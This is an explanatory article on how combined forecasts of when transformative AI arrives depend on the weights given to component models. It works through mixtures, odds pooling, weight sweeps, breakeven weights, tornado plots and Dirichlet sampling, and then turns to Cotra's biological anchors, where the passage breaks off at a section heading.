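# How much combined AI arrival-date forecasts depend on the weights given to their component models

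## What a combined arrival-date forecast is and why its weights are disputed

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers have used several methods to estimate when it will arrive. Some compare the computation used to train AI systems with the computation in a human brain, some count the decades of AI research that have passed without success, some extrapolate recent measurements of what AI systems can do, and others ask experts. These methods give different dates, often decades apart. A combined forecast gives each method a share, called a weight, and averages the results into a single set of probabilities.

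In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, combined three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. The group uses this name for AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's forecasters each chose their own weights for the three methods. Such weights are judgments, and informed people disagree about them. The headline date alone does not show how much it depends on the weights.

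### Reading an arrival-date distribution

An arrival-date distribution gives, for each year t, the probability F(t) that the named kind of AI has arrived by then. F(t) never falls as t increases, because anything that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050.

A review by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, includes two forecasts for transformative AI (TAI) that differ sharply. One comes from biological anchors, a model by Ajeya Cotra that uses the computation done by brains and evolution to estimate how much is needed to train TAI, then projects when a developer could afford that much. The other comes from semi-informative priors, a model by Tom Davidson that leaves out such detail and bases its forecast on how long AI research has gone on without producing TAI. The review covers forecasts from around 2022, so its figures are useful for illustrating the arithmetic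 but are not current estimates.

| Component model | TAI by 2030 | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |

The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%. For biological anchors that is 2052, which means even odds of arrival by then. That year is not necessarily the most likely one, and much of the probability lies far from it.

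Tail probabilities describe that remainder. The early tail is the probability that TAI arrives before some near date, here 8% by 2030. The late tail is the probability that it has not arrived by some distant date, here 22% at the end of the century. Two distributions can have the same median but very different tails. Someone deciding on precautions that must be in place by 2030 needs the early tail and may find the median of little use.

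A distribution may level off below 100%, because a model can allow that TAI never comes. If it levels off below 50%, it has no median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how easily a reader can miss this levelling off. The institute's panel of AI experts gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI, roughly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel does reach such agreement before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

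Multiplying those three figures by 80% gives 20%, 40% and 60%. This is only an illustration, since each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. Even so, the date by which the panel as a whole sees an even chance is evidently later than 2050. An even chance overall requires 62.5% on the conditional curve (0.5 divided by 0.8), which it reaches somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The remaining 20% covers both arrival after the end of the century and no arrival at all.

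Some curves imply that TAI will eventually arrive. Where a source had published figures for only a few dates, Epoch AI filled in the rest with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with a long right-hand tail. The cumulative probability under a gamma distribution approaches 100% as the date gets later, so doubt about whether TAI will ever arrive is represented as a chance that it arrives many centuries from now. Epoch AI's combination of explicit models reaches 90% only in the year 3022.

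### Two rules for combining distributions

The most common way to combine component models is the mixture, or linear pool. At each date it takes the weighted average of their probabilities:

F(t) = w1·F1(t) + w2·F2(t) + ... + wn·Fn(t)

Here F1 to Fn are the distributions of the component models, and w1 to wn are their weights, which are non-negative and add up to one. With a weight of 0.5 on each model in the table, the combined probability of TAI by 2050 is 0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 11% = 29%. The combined probability for a date depends only on the component probabilities for that date and always lies between the lowest and highest of them.

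To find the combined median, the analyst has to build the whole combined curve and find where it crosses 50%. The combined median is not the average of the component medians, which can't be calculated here anyway because one of them has no stated date. With equal weights, the two models give a 49% chance of arrival by 2100, so the combined median falls after 2100, even though one model's own median is 2052.

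The main alternative is geometric pooling of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). This method raises each component's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and converts the product back into a probability. For 2050, the two components' odds are 0.47/0.53 = 0.887 and 0.11/0.89 = 0.124. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of their product, 0.331, which gives a probability of about 25%, compared with 29% from the mixture.

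Larger gaps appear when one component is close to zero. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and does not know which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, while pooling the odds geometrically gives about 3.2%. The plain average makes sense if exactly one expert is right and the person cannot tell which, because a half chance of each figure comes to 5.5%. Under geometric pooling, a component that gives exactly zero makes the combined probability zero however small its weight, whereas in a mixture it adds nothing.

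*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) describes a formal advantage of geometric pooling called external Bayesianity. If every member of a group learns the same new fact, the result is the same whether they revise their opinions before pooling them or pool first and then revise the pool. Linear pooling guarantees this only when one member has all the weight. But the geometric result can depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. In one of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two people both put the chance of no rain at 50% but differ over whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the analyst pools over heavy rain, light rain and no rain, the group's chance of no rain becomes 52%.

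### What a weight means

A weight can be either the probability that a model's assumptions are right or a rating of how far to trust a source. Epoch AI asked its staff for both kinds. They estimated how likely it was that each explicit model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate, and how likely it was that each human forecaster was well calibrated, meaning that events the forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Epoch AI then combined the models' forecasts using a mixture and the people's forecasts using geometric pooling.

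The first meaning suits the mixture because the formula then follows from the rules of probability. If exactly one of several sets of assumptions is true, the probability of TAI by a given date is found by multiplying the probability that each set is true by the probability of TAI by that date given that set, then adding the results. This sum is the mixture, with each model's weight equal to the probability that its assumptions are true. The formula can't be derived this way from trust ratings. Someone who trusts one well-informed forecaster at 60% and another at 40% isn't claiming that only one of them is right, since each may hold part of the relevant evidence.

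The derivation also requires the models' assumptions to exclude one another and together cover every possibility, which is not true of most sets of models. Suppose an analyst gives biological anchors a 30% chance of being right, semi-informative priors 20%, and the possibility that both are wrong 50%. Because the two models' weights must add up to one, analysts usually drop the last figure and rescale the others to 0.6 and 0.4, which gives about 33% for TAI by 2050. But if the analyst thinks the chance by 2050 is only 10% when both models are wrong, the full sum is 21%. If the analyst puts that chance at 60%, the sum is 46%. Rescaling amounts to assuming that the chance would still be about 33% if both models were wrong.

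Epoch AI warned readers not to take its weights as exact probabilities and called them a rough guide to the "relative trustworthiness" of each source, so in practice the two meanings overlap. Statisticians have not agreed on a single meaning either. Genest and McConway (1990), in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*, reviewed several competing interpretations. A later paper, *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling*, proposes another, which ties the weights to the reliability of jurors in Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes.

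The weights that make a combined forecast perform well differ from the probabilities that its component models are true, even where plenty of outcomes are available. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) studied mixtures whose weights maximise the log score, a standard measure that is higher when a forecast gave more probability to what then happened. The best mixture generally spreads its weight over several models, even when accumulating evidence would push the probability that one of them is true towards 100%.

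### Why past performance cannot settle the weights

A weather service can weight its models by how accurate each was over a thousand past days. Nobody can score an arrival-date model on the event it forecasts, because TAI has not arrived. Its arrival will provide only one outcome, too late to use in setting the weights.

Its absence so far is evidence of a sort, and a result that Elkin and Pettigrew credit to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa makes it possible to measure how much. In a mixture of two components, let λ be the weight on the first, and let P(E) and Q(E) be the probabilities that the first and second gave to some observation E. Once E has occurred, the new weight on the first component is

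λ′ = λP(E) / (λP(E) + (1 − λ)Q(E))

Each component gains or loses weight according to the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose that biological anchors and semi-informative priors start with equal weights and that 2030 passes without TAI. The first model gave this a probability of 92% and the second gave it 94%, so the weight on biological anchors falls from 0.5 to 0.495. The models' probabilities of no TAI by 2050 are 53% and 89%. If that year also passes without TAI, the weight drops to 0.37, which is a smaller change than a single conversation between two forecasters might produce.

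One possible way around the problem is to score forecasters on nearer events and use those scores to judge their long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports discouraging results from a 2022 tournament of 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with participants' views about long-run risks to humanity, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

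This evidence is indirect because it concerns people's estimates of risk, not models of arrival dates, and later questions may still reveal a link. The same results also show how much a track record depends on the choice of questions. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. On four questions about AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Someone could cite the first comparison to support equal weights and the second to support giving the experts more weight.

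The component forecasts also predict different milestones, which adds to the difficulty. One of the models in Epoch AI's review estimates when scientists could emulate a whole human brain on a computer. That would probably be transformative, but TAI could come without it. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, was forecasting a system able to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Someone may give the brain model a low weight because they doubt its reasoning, or because they doubt that brain emulation has much to do with the arrival of TAI. The weight alone does not show which, and better evidence on either question would leave the other open.

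The remaining disagreement is largely about kinds of reasoning. Some people put more trust in detailed models of computing power and algorithms, which forecasters call the inside view, while others prefer broad historical base rates, the outside view. People do change their minds about this. Samotsvety moved its dates considerably earlier after its September 2022 report, and Epoch AI identified a shift from outside-view to inside-view models as a large part of the reason.

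### The question that a weight test answers

Changing the weights changes how much each component model's curve counts in the average, but not the curves themselves. If an input to one model changes instead, such as a faster fall in the price of computing, that model's curve moves and the weights stay the same.

Weight sensitivity analysis deals with the first kind of change. It holds the component curves fixed and tests how much the combined result changes under weights that another informed person might choose, and whether the change is large enough to alter a conclusion or a decision. Analysts do this with weight sweeps, tornado plots and breakeven weights.

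How much the weights matter can differ from one date to another within the same forecast. If the weight on biological anchors rises from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on semi-informative priors, the combined probability of transformative AI rises from 6.6% to 7.4% by 2030 and from 22% to 36% by 2050. Two people who disagree about the weights could still agree on any plan that depends only on the 2030 figure, but they would have reason to disagree about a plan that depends on the 2050 figure.

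## How to test a forecast against other weights

The simplest weight test uses only two component models. In this invented example, model A spreads the chance of arrival evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2037, or 10% per year. Model B spreads it evenly over the sixty years from 2030 to 2090, or about 1.7% per year. Dates count from the start of the year, so 2052.5 is the middle of 2052. Model A's median is 2032 and model B's is 2060.

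### Sweeping one weight

A weight sweep recalculates the combined forecast as one model's weight goes from 0 to 1. The analyst gives model A a weight w and model B the remaining 1 − w, builds the mixture, records the results of interest, then repeats this for the next value of w.

| Weight on A | Arrival by 2035 | Arrival by 2050 | Combined median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 33% | 2060.0 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 40% | 2056.7 |
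| 0.2 | 23% | 47% | 2052.5 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 53% | 2047.1 |
| 0.4 | 37% | 60% | 2040.0 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 67% | 2036.0 |
| 0.6 | 51% | 73% | 2034.8 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 87% | 2033.1 |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 2032.0 |

In the row for 0.4, model A's probability has reached 100% by 2040, and model B's is 16.7% because ten of its sixty years have passed. The combined probability is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 16.7% = 50%, so the combined median is 2040. Whenever the median falls after 2037, it equals 2030 + 60(0.5 − w)/(1 − w), where w is model A's weight.

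Realistic component curves rarely allow a closed formula for the combined median. *Mixing it up* (2024), a paper on inflation forecasts, notes that even a mixture of normal distributions has no closed formula for its quantiles, and uses numerical root finding instead. To find a median this way, a program tries a date, compares the combined probability of arrival by that date with 50%, and moves earlier or later until the two match.

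In the table, both probabilities rise by about 7 percentage points for every 0.1 of weight added to A, but the median changes unevenly. Raising the weight on A from 0.3 to 0.4 makes the median seven years earlier, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 makes it little more than one year earlier. The median falls more and more steeply until the weight reaches about 0.43, and then the decline abruptly slows.

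### Why the median has a kink

At a weight of 0.434 on model A, the combined median is exactly 2037, when model A's range ends. At this weight, the combined curve rises by about 5.3 percentage points a year before 2037, while both models add probability, but by only 0.9 points a year afterwards, when only model B does. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small change in its height moves the median by many years.

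The size of the movement follows from the definition of the median. Let Q be the combined median, so that F(Q) = 0.5. Moving a small amount of weight ε from model j to model i changes the combined probability at Q by ε(Fi(Q) − Fj(Q)), because model i's figure now counts for ε more and model j's for ε less. If the change is positive, the curve is already above 50% at Q, so the new median is earlier. How much earlier depends on the combined density f(Q), which is the probability per year around that date. Going back d years removes about f(Q) × d of probability, so d has to equal ε(Fi(Q) − Fj(Q))/f(Q). Per unit of weight moved, the median therefore changes at the rate

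dQ/dw = −(Fi(Q) − Fj(Q)) / f(Q)

With a weight of 0.4 on A, the median is 2040. The two models' probabilities of arrival by then differ by 0.833, and the combined forecast's probability density is 0.01 a year, so each percentage point of weight moves the median by ten months. With a weight of 0.5, the median is 2036. The models' probabilities differ by 0.8 and the density is 0.058 a year, so each percentage point moves the median by about 50 days. Nearly all the difference in sensitivity comes from the density, because the gap between the models' probabilities is almost the same in both cases.

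Published component curves are usually smooth, so the slope of a sweep changes gradually. But the median can jump if there is a gap between two models where neither places any probability. Suppose model B covered 2050 to 2110, leaving no probability between 2037 and 2050. Raising the weight on A from 0.49 to 0.51 would then move the median from 2051.2 to 2036.8. *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models* (2017) treats quantiles as a continuous function of the weights, but it requires the component curves to be continuous and strictly increasing over the same interval, which rules out models that place arrival in separate periods.

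The two models' percentiles also help in interpreting a combined median. Bernard and Vanduffel (2014) showed how to calculate a quantile of a two-component mixture exactly from the quantiles of its components in *Quantile of a Mixture*. With equal weights on A and B, the combined median of 2036 is model A's 90th percentile and model B's 10th. Arrival will therefore probably come well before 2036 if model A is right and well after it if model B is right.

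### What no choice of weights can change

Some questions need no sweep at all. For two models, the combined probability of arrival by date t is

F(t) = Fj(t) + w(Fi(t) − Fj(t))

The combined probability is linear in w, so the probability columns in the table rise evenly. With more models, it is still a weighted average of fixed numbers, so it stays between the lowest and highest component probabilities. The same is true of the late tail, 1 − F(t).

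Similarly, the combined median must lie between the earliest and latest component medians, which for A and B are 2032 and 2060. Before the earliest median, every model gives a probability below 50%, so their weighted average is also below 50%. By the latest median, every model has reached at least 50%, so the average has too. The same limits apply to geometric pooling of odds, because the pooled probability at each date also lies between the lowest and highest component probabilities. If one model has no median because it levels off below 50%, only the early limit remains.

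With equal weights on A and B, the average of the component medians is 2046, ten years later than the median of the mixture. Averaging dates is a different way to combine forecasts, which *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020) calls a quantile mixture. At each probability level, it averages the dates at which the components reach that level. With equal weights, it spreads the probability of arrival evenly from 2028.5 to 2063.5.

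Under that rule, the median moves in a straight line as the weight changes, but the averaged distribution loses both tails. It gives no chance of arrival after mid-2063, although model B puts 44% of its probability there and the equally weighted mixture puts 22%. An analyst therefore needs to know which rule produced a forecast before testing its weights, because forecasts made under the two rules can respond quite differently to the same change.

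### Breakeven weights

A breakeven weight is the weight at which a stated conclusion flips. Suppose the conclusion is that the probability of arrival by date t is at least p. Setting the straight line for F(t) equal to p and solving for w gives

w* = (p − Fj(t)) / (Fi(t) − Fj(t))

Model A gives an 80% probability of arrival by 2035, and model B gives 8.3%. The combined probability reaches 50% when A's weight is (0.5 − 0.083)/(0.8 − 0.083) = 0.58, so the claim that arrival by 2035 is at least as likely as not holds only at that weight or higher. A claim about the median uses the same calculation with p set to 50%. For example, the combined median is 2040 or earlier whenever A's weight is at least 0.4.

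A breakeven weight does not always exist. Model A gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2030 and model B gives 0%, so no weighting of the two can produce 40%, and the formula returns an impossible weight of 1.33. Both models give at least a 33% chance of arrival by 2050, so every weighting puts the chance above 10%, and the formula for a 10% threshold returns a negative number. Two people who accept both models' curves cannot disagree about either conclusion just because they weight the models differently. When the models give the same probability for a date, the weights do not affect the combined probability, and the formula would divide by zero.

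A breakeven weight can also look more exact than it is. Biological anchors and semi-informative priors gave probabilities of 8% and 6% for TAI by 2030, so the breakeven weight on biological anchors is 0.5 if the threshold for the combined probability is 7%, and 0.75 if it is 7.5%. Few people could justify choosing a threshold to within half a percentage point.

Government economists use the same idea when they compare spending options. Designing Buildings' *Switching values* quotes a 2018 definition from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, which describes the switching value as the point at which uncertain costs or benefits would change which option is preferred. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* also has a chapter on switching values. In a combined forecast the uncertain quantity is the weight, and the analyst can compare its breakeven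 value with the weights that informed people hold.

### Building a tornado plot

With three or more models, a single sweep covers only a small part of the possible weightings. A tornado plot shows the effects of several weights on one chart. *Trimming the UCERF2 Hazard Logic Tree* (Porter, Field and Milner, 2012) describes how to construct one for any set of inputs. The analyst first computes the result with every input at a baseline value. For each input in turn, the analyst then computes the result at a low value and at a high value, keeping the other inputs at baseline. The distance between these two results is that input's swing. Each input gets a horizontal bar running from one result to the other, with the widest bar on top, and a vertical line marks the baseline result.

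One study applied this method to a model of earthquake damage in California with 1,920 combinations of modelling choices. At the baseline, the expected yearly cost of repairing the state's wood-framed houses was $1.22 billion. The choice of model for how earthquakes recur moved that figure by $0.57 billion, and the least influential choice moved it by $0.01 billion. Keeping alternatives only for the most important choices reduced the 1,920 combinations to 40, with almost the same average and spread. Using a second baseline reversed the order of the second and third most influential choices but identified the same important ones.

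Those inputs were choices between models, which have no natural low or high value. In *Trimming a hazard logic tree with a new model-order-reduction technique* (2017), Porter, Field and Milner later judged a probabilistic method better suited to them. Weights do run from low to high, but moving one from its baseline value means moving at least one other, because they must sum to one. Analysts commonly rescale all the others by the same factor, which preserves their ratios.

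Suppose a third invented model, C, spreads arrival evenly from 2035 to 2055, and the baseline weights are 0.3 on A, 0.4 on B and 0.3 on C. The combined median is then 2042.7. If A's weight is lowered to 0.1, B and C share the remaining 0.9 in their baseline ratio of 4 to 3, so B gets 0.514 and C gets 0.386. The median becomes 2047.8. Moving each weight 0.2 below and 0.2 above its baseline in this way gives the bars of the tornado plot.

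| Weight varied | Range | Median at low weight | Median at high weight | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.5 | 2047.8 | 2036.2 | about 12 years |
| B | 0.2 to 0.6 | 2038.6 | 2047.5 | about 9 years |
| C | 0.1 to 0.5 | 2040.3 | 2043.8 | about 3.5 years |

With proportional rescaling, each bar is a two-model sweep between the chosen model and a fixed blend of the others. The rate and breakeven formulas still apply, with the blend in place of model j. They also explain why the bars differ in length. At the baseline median, model A gives 100% and the blend of B and C gives 29%, so moving weight between them has a large effect. The effect is much smaller for model C, which gives 38% compared with 55% for the blend of A and B.

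The order of the bars depends on which result the chart shows. If the analyst plots the probability of arrival by 2035 instead of the median, A's bar is 30 percentage points long, C's is 16 and B's is 13. Model C hardly affects the median, but it affects the 2035 probability more than model B does, which matters to someone planning for early arrival.

### How a tornado plot can mislead

*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) states that the main advantage of changing one input at a time is that any change in the result must be due to that input. This doesn't hold for weights, because raising one always lowers another. Model C's bar shows how much the result can depend on which other models lose weight when C's weight is raised.

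| Where C's extra weight comes from | Median with 0.1 on C | Median with 0.5 on C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in proportion | 2040.3 | 2043.8 |
| A only | 2036.1 | 2046.6 |
| B only | 2045.0 | 2041.5 |

Moving weight from A to C makes the median about ten years later, while moving it from B to C makes the median earlier. The proportional rule produces a bar of the same length as the last row, but in the opposite direction. None of the three rules is correct in general. Someone who thinks C is a better version of A should take the weight from A. If a chart doesn't state its rule, readers can't tell whether it answers their question. Awotwe, Paulden and colleagues (2016) warned in *Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis* that conventional tornado diagrams give biased results when inputs are correlated, and weights are correlated because they must sum to one.

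The ranges need as much scrutiny as the rescaling rule, because the length of a bar depends on both how sensitive the result is to a weight and how far the analyst varies that weight. If an analyst feels confident about model A and varies its weight only from 0.25 to 0.35, while leaving the other ranges alone, A's bar shrinks from about 12 years to about 3.3, and A drops from the top of the chart to the bottom.

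Finding breakeven weights doesn't require choosing a range of weights to test. When the other two weights are rescaled in proportion, the combined median reaches 2040 if A's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.37, if B's falls from 0.4 to 0.27, or if C's falls from 0.3 to 0.09. The reader can then judge how plausible each change is.

A bar also shows only the two ends of a range. A's bar does not show the kink at a weight of about 0.44. A spiderplot would, because it draws the full sweeps as lines on one graph. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends often using both, because tornado diagrams can summarise many variables and spiderplots give more information about fewer.

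Finally, the separate bars don't show the effect of changing several weights at once. No bar for A, B or C reaches 2048, but weights of 0.1 on A, 0.6 on B and 0.3 on C, all within their ranges, give a median of 2049.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, showed how quickly this problem grows with the number of inputs. They treated the possible input values as a cube with the baseline at its centre. Changing one input at a time never leaves the sphere that touches the cube's faces, so it misses the corners. The sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions and a quarter of one percent in ten.

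They made an exception for models known to be linear. The combined probability for a fixed date is linear in the weights, so the component probabilities are enough to work out the effect of any joint change in the weights. The combined median, which most headlines about arrival dates report, can't be worked out from the component medians in this way.

### Sampling whole sets of weights

Analysts usually change all the weights together, thousands of times, and examine the spread of results. Each set of weights must be random, non-negative numbers that add up to one. The Dirichlet distribution generates such sets, using one positive parameter αi for each model. To draw a set, a program takes a random number for each model from a gamma distribution with shape αi and divides each number by the total. The average weight on model i is αi divided by the sum of all the parameters.

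If every αi equals 1, all possible sets of weights are equally likely. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) used this setting to draw 5,000 sets of weights and test whether a ranking of medical image classifiers was sensitive to its equal weighting of eight performance measures. Smaller values of αi make extreme weights more likely. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) plots 5,000 draws for three components at several settings, including 0.1 and 0.01. At 0.01, most draws put almost all the weight on a single component.

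For three models, the possible sets of weights form a triangle, so results can be calculated exactly from areas within it, without sampling. With every αi equal to 1, the combined median of A, B and C falls before 2042.4 in half of all weightings, between 2033.4 and 2052.5 in 90%, and in 2040 or earlier in 40%. A sample of 5,000 draws would normally estimate that last share to within about 1.4 percentage points. The spread of medians is much wider than any bar in the tornado plot, partly because some weightings rely almost entirely on one model.

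Few people would consider all those weightings equally reasonable, so an alternative is to centre the draws on the baseline by setting αi to κ times the baseline weight. A larger κ keeps the draws closer to the baseline. The standard deviation of a weight with baseline value m is the square root of m(1 − m)/(κ + 1). For model A, whose baseline weight is 0.3, this is 0.10 when κ is 20 and 0.05 when κ is 100. About 23% of draws have a combined median of 2040 or earlier when κ is 20, and about 6% do when κ is 100.

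Sampling still requires judgment, because the analyst has to choose κ instead of the ranges in a tornado plot. The analyst should therefore report results for more than one value. *PECR* (2026), which describes a method for ranking software vulnerabilities by urgency, took 10,000 draws at each of three κ values (20, 50 and 100). It treats these values as sensitivity scenarios, not as a distribution of anyone's beliefs. By the same reasoning, the 23% figure is the share of sampled weightings that put the median before 2040, not the probability that the right weights do.

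In the broadest of *PECR*'s three tests, a typical draw kept nine of the original ten most urgent vulnerabilities in the top ten, but one of the ten stayed there in only 58% of draws. Typical results can hide this kind of instability, which is a reason to report how often each conclusion of interest from an arrival-date forecast holds across draws, as well as the typical change in the median.

If several people have stated their own weights, the analyst can estimate κ from those weights. *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems* (2022) describes a statistical model in which each person's weights vary around a shared centre, and a concentration parameter controls how closely they cluster. Fitting such a model makes the spread of the draws reflect actual disagreement. With only three or four forecasters, the estimate would be rough, and if they had influenced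 each other, the spread would probably be too narrow.

Analysts can also add sampled results to a tornado diagram. *Javelin Diagrams* proposes an extended version that shows the probability that a decision changes when uncertain inputs vary.

### Evidence from earthquake forecasts

Earthquake researchers face a comparable weighting problem. They predict how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake by combining several equations, using weights that partly reflect expert judgment. Delavaud, Cotton and colleagues (2012), in *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe*, asked six experts to weight a set of candidate equations and also tested the equations against recorded earthquakes. Most of the experts wanted more guidance, including on what the weights were meant to represent.

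For regions with active shallow faults, the group chose four equations and proposed seven sets of weights for them. Its preferred set was 0.35, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.20. Using the other sets instead changed the predicted shaking by roughly 5 to 15%, which Delavaud and colleagues called a moderate impact. They concluded that the weights mattered less than the choice of equations. According to Delavaud and colleagues, Sabetta, Lucantoni and colleagues (2005) had similarly found, in *Sensitivity of PSHA results to ground motion prediction relations and logic-tree weights*, that weights had no significant effect once a forecast included four or more equations.

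These results partly reflect how similar the tested weights were. For earthquakes on a known fault, two of the four equations predicted shaking about 60% stronger than the other two. The preferred set gave those two higher equations a combined weight of 0.55, and the largest change in predicted shaking, nearly 15%, came from raising that weight to 0.80. In subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another, two equations predicted shaking about six times as strong as the others, yet the results changed by no more than about 10%. The only alternative tested there lowered the combined weight of the two higher equations from 0.6 to 0.5.

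Leaving an equation out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so a finding that choosing equations matters more than weighting them may mean only that removing an equation is a larger change than adjusting its weight. The finding of Sabetta and colleagues gives some reason to expect that a forecast with many components will be less sensitive to its weights than one with two. But it gives no reason to expect low sensitivity in a forecast whose component medians are decades apart and whose critics would put most of the weight on a single model.

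New Zealand's 2022 earthquake hazard model took its weights from a formal survey of experts. In *Hazard Sensitivities Associated with Ground-Motion Characterization Modeling*, Bora, Bradley and colleagues (2024) included a comparison with equal weights among their checks.

### What interactive tools add and hide

A published sweep or tornado plot covers the weights its author considered. An interactive tool lets readers enter their own and recomputes the forecast immediately. Someone who would give model A a weight of 0.8 can see that the median is 2033.1 instead of estimating it from a chart. Two people who disagree about the weights can enter both sets and see whether the result they care about changes. If the tool displays the whole combined curve, readers can check the tails as well as the median.

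An interactive tool's default weights influence what readers learn from it. If a tool for models A and B opens with equal weights, a reader who raises A's weight to 0.6 sees the median change by about a year and may conclude that the weights hardly matter. If the tool had opened with A's weight at 0.3, the same increase of 0.1 would have moved the median by seven years. Readers who change nothing see only the forecast under the designer's weights, and may not realise that those weights are a judgment. A small graph beside each slider, showing the median at every weight, would show both groups how typical their starting point is.

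Sliders also encourage people to change one weight at a time, which has the weakness that Saltelli and colleagues described, and the tool often rescales the other weights without showing it. Suppose a tool for all three models rescales in proportion, and a reader wants 0.5 on A and 0.4 on B. The reader sets A first, which leaves B at 0.286 and C at 0.214. Raising B to 0.4 then shrinks the other two, and A ends up at 0.42, so the reader sees a forecast for weights they did not choose. A lock on each slider would prevent this, as would a box for typing a complete set of weights.

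## Biological anchors: six estimates of the computation needed, one weighted average

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft forecast that gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander says that date is no longer plausible. He puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and notes that Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022. In 2026, however, the median forecast for AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was still 2050 or later. Six years of data have shown that at least one of Cotra's inputs was badly wrong, and anyone can use her public spreadsheet to check whether different weights would have helped.

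In Cotra's version, transformative AI is a single trained model that people run in many copies. She used the date when a developer could afford to train it as a proxy for its arrival. The anchors are her estimates of how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

### Six ways to estimate the computation

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to estimate the computation that produced it. The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs while growing up. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years (10⁹ seconds), the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the median about a thousandfold, partly because AI models needed far more data than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on roughly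 a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average population of 10²¹ ancestors, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, or 10⁴ FLOP per second. Together they would have performed 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution.

Three more anchors start from a neural network that runs on about ten times the brain's computing power. Cotra estimated the training computation as

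F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the network performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs, based on how data requirements have grown with the size of past models. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse.

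Cotra's central values were 10¹⁶ for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P, but she called H her largest source of uncertainty. Each training example takes millions of times more computation if the network has to learn from projects that last years than if it can learn everything it needs from tasks that take seconds. She split the possibilities into short (up to 17 minutes), medium (up to about 12 days) and long (up to 32 years) horizons.

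The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computing power and the long horizon but assumes only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. With so few parameters, the network needs far fewer examples.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
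| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than all of these | none | 10% |

The table shows two values for two of the weights because the sources differ. Epoch AI's visual summary of the forecast gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, while a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet that other researchers filled in has 20% for the short and 15% for the long. The last row is the 10% that Cotra reserved for the possibility that training would take more computation than any of the anchors implies.

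She chose the weights by judging how plausible each anchor was. The lifetime anchor implied a large chance that a company could already have trained transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, but no company had. The genome anchor implied that a few million dollars was enough to train a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person does, which nobody had done either.

Cotra also cut each anchor's distribution to reflect what developers had already tried. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and partly discounted amounts up to 10²⁷. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and she counted those losses against the two anchors when setting their weights. She described this as a loose approximation of a Bayesian update, in which a hypothesis loses weight if what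 happened was unlikely under it.

### From computation to a date

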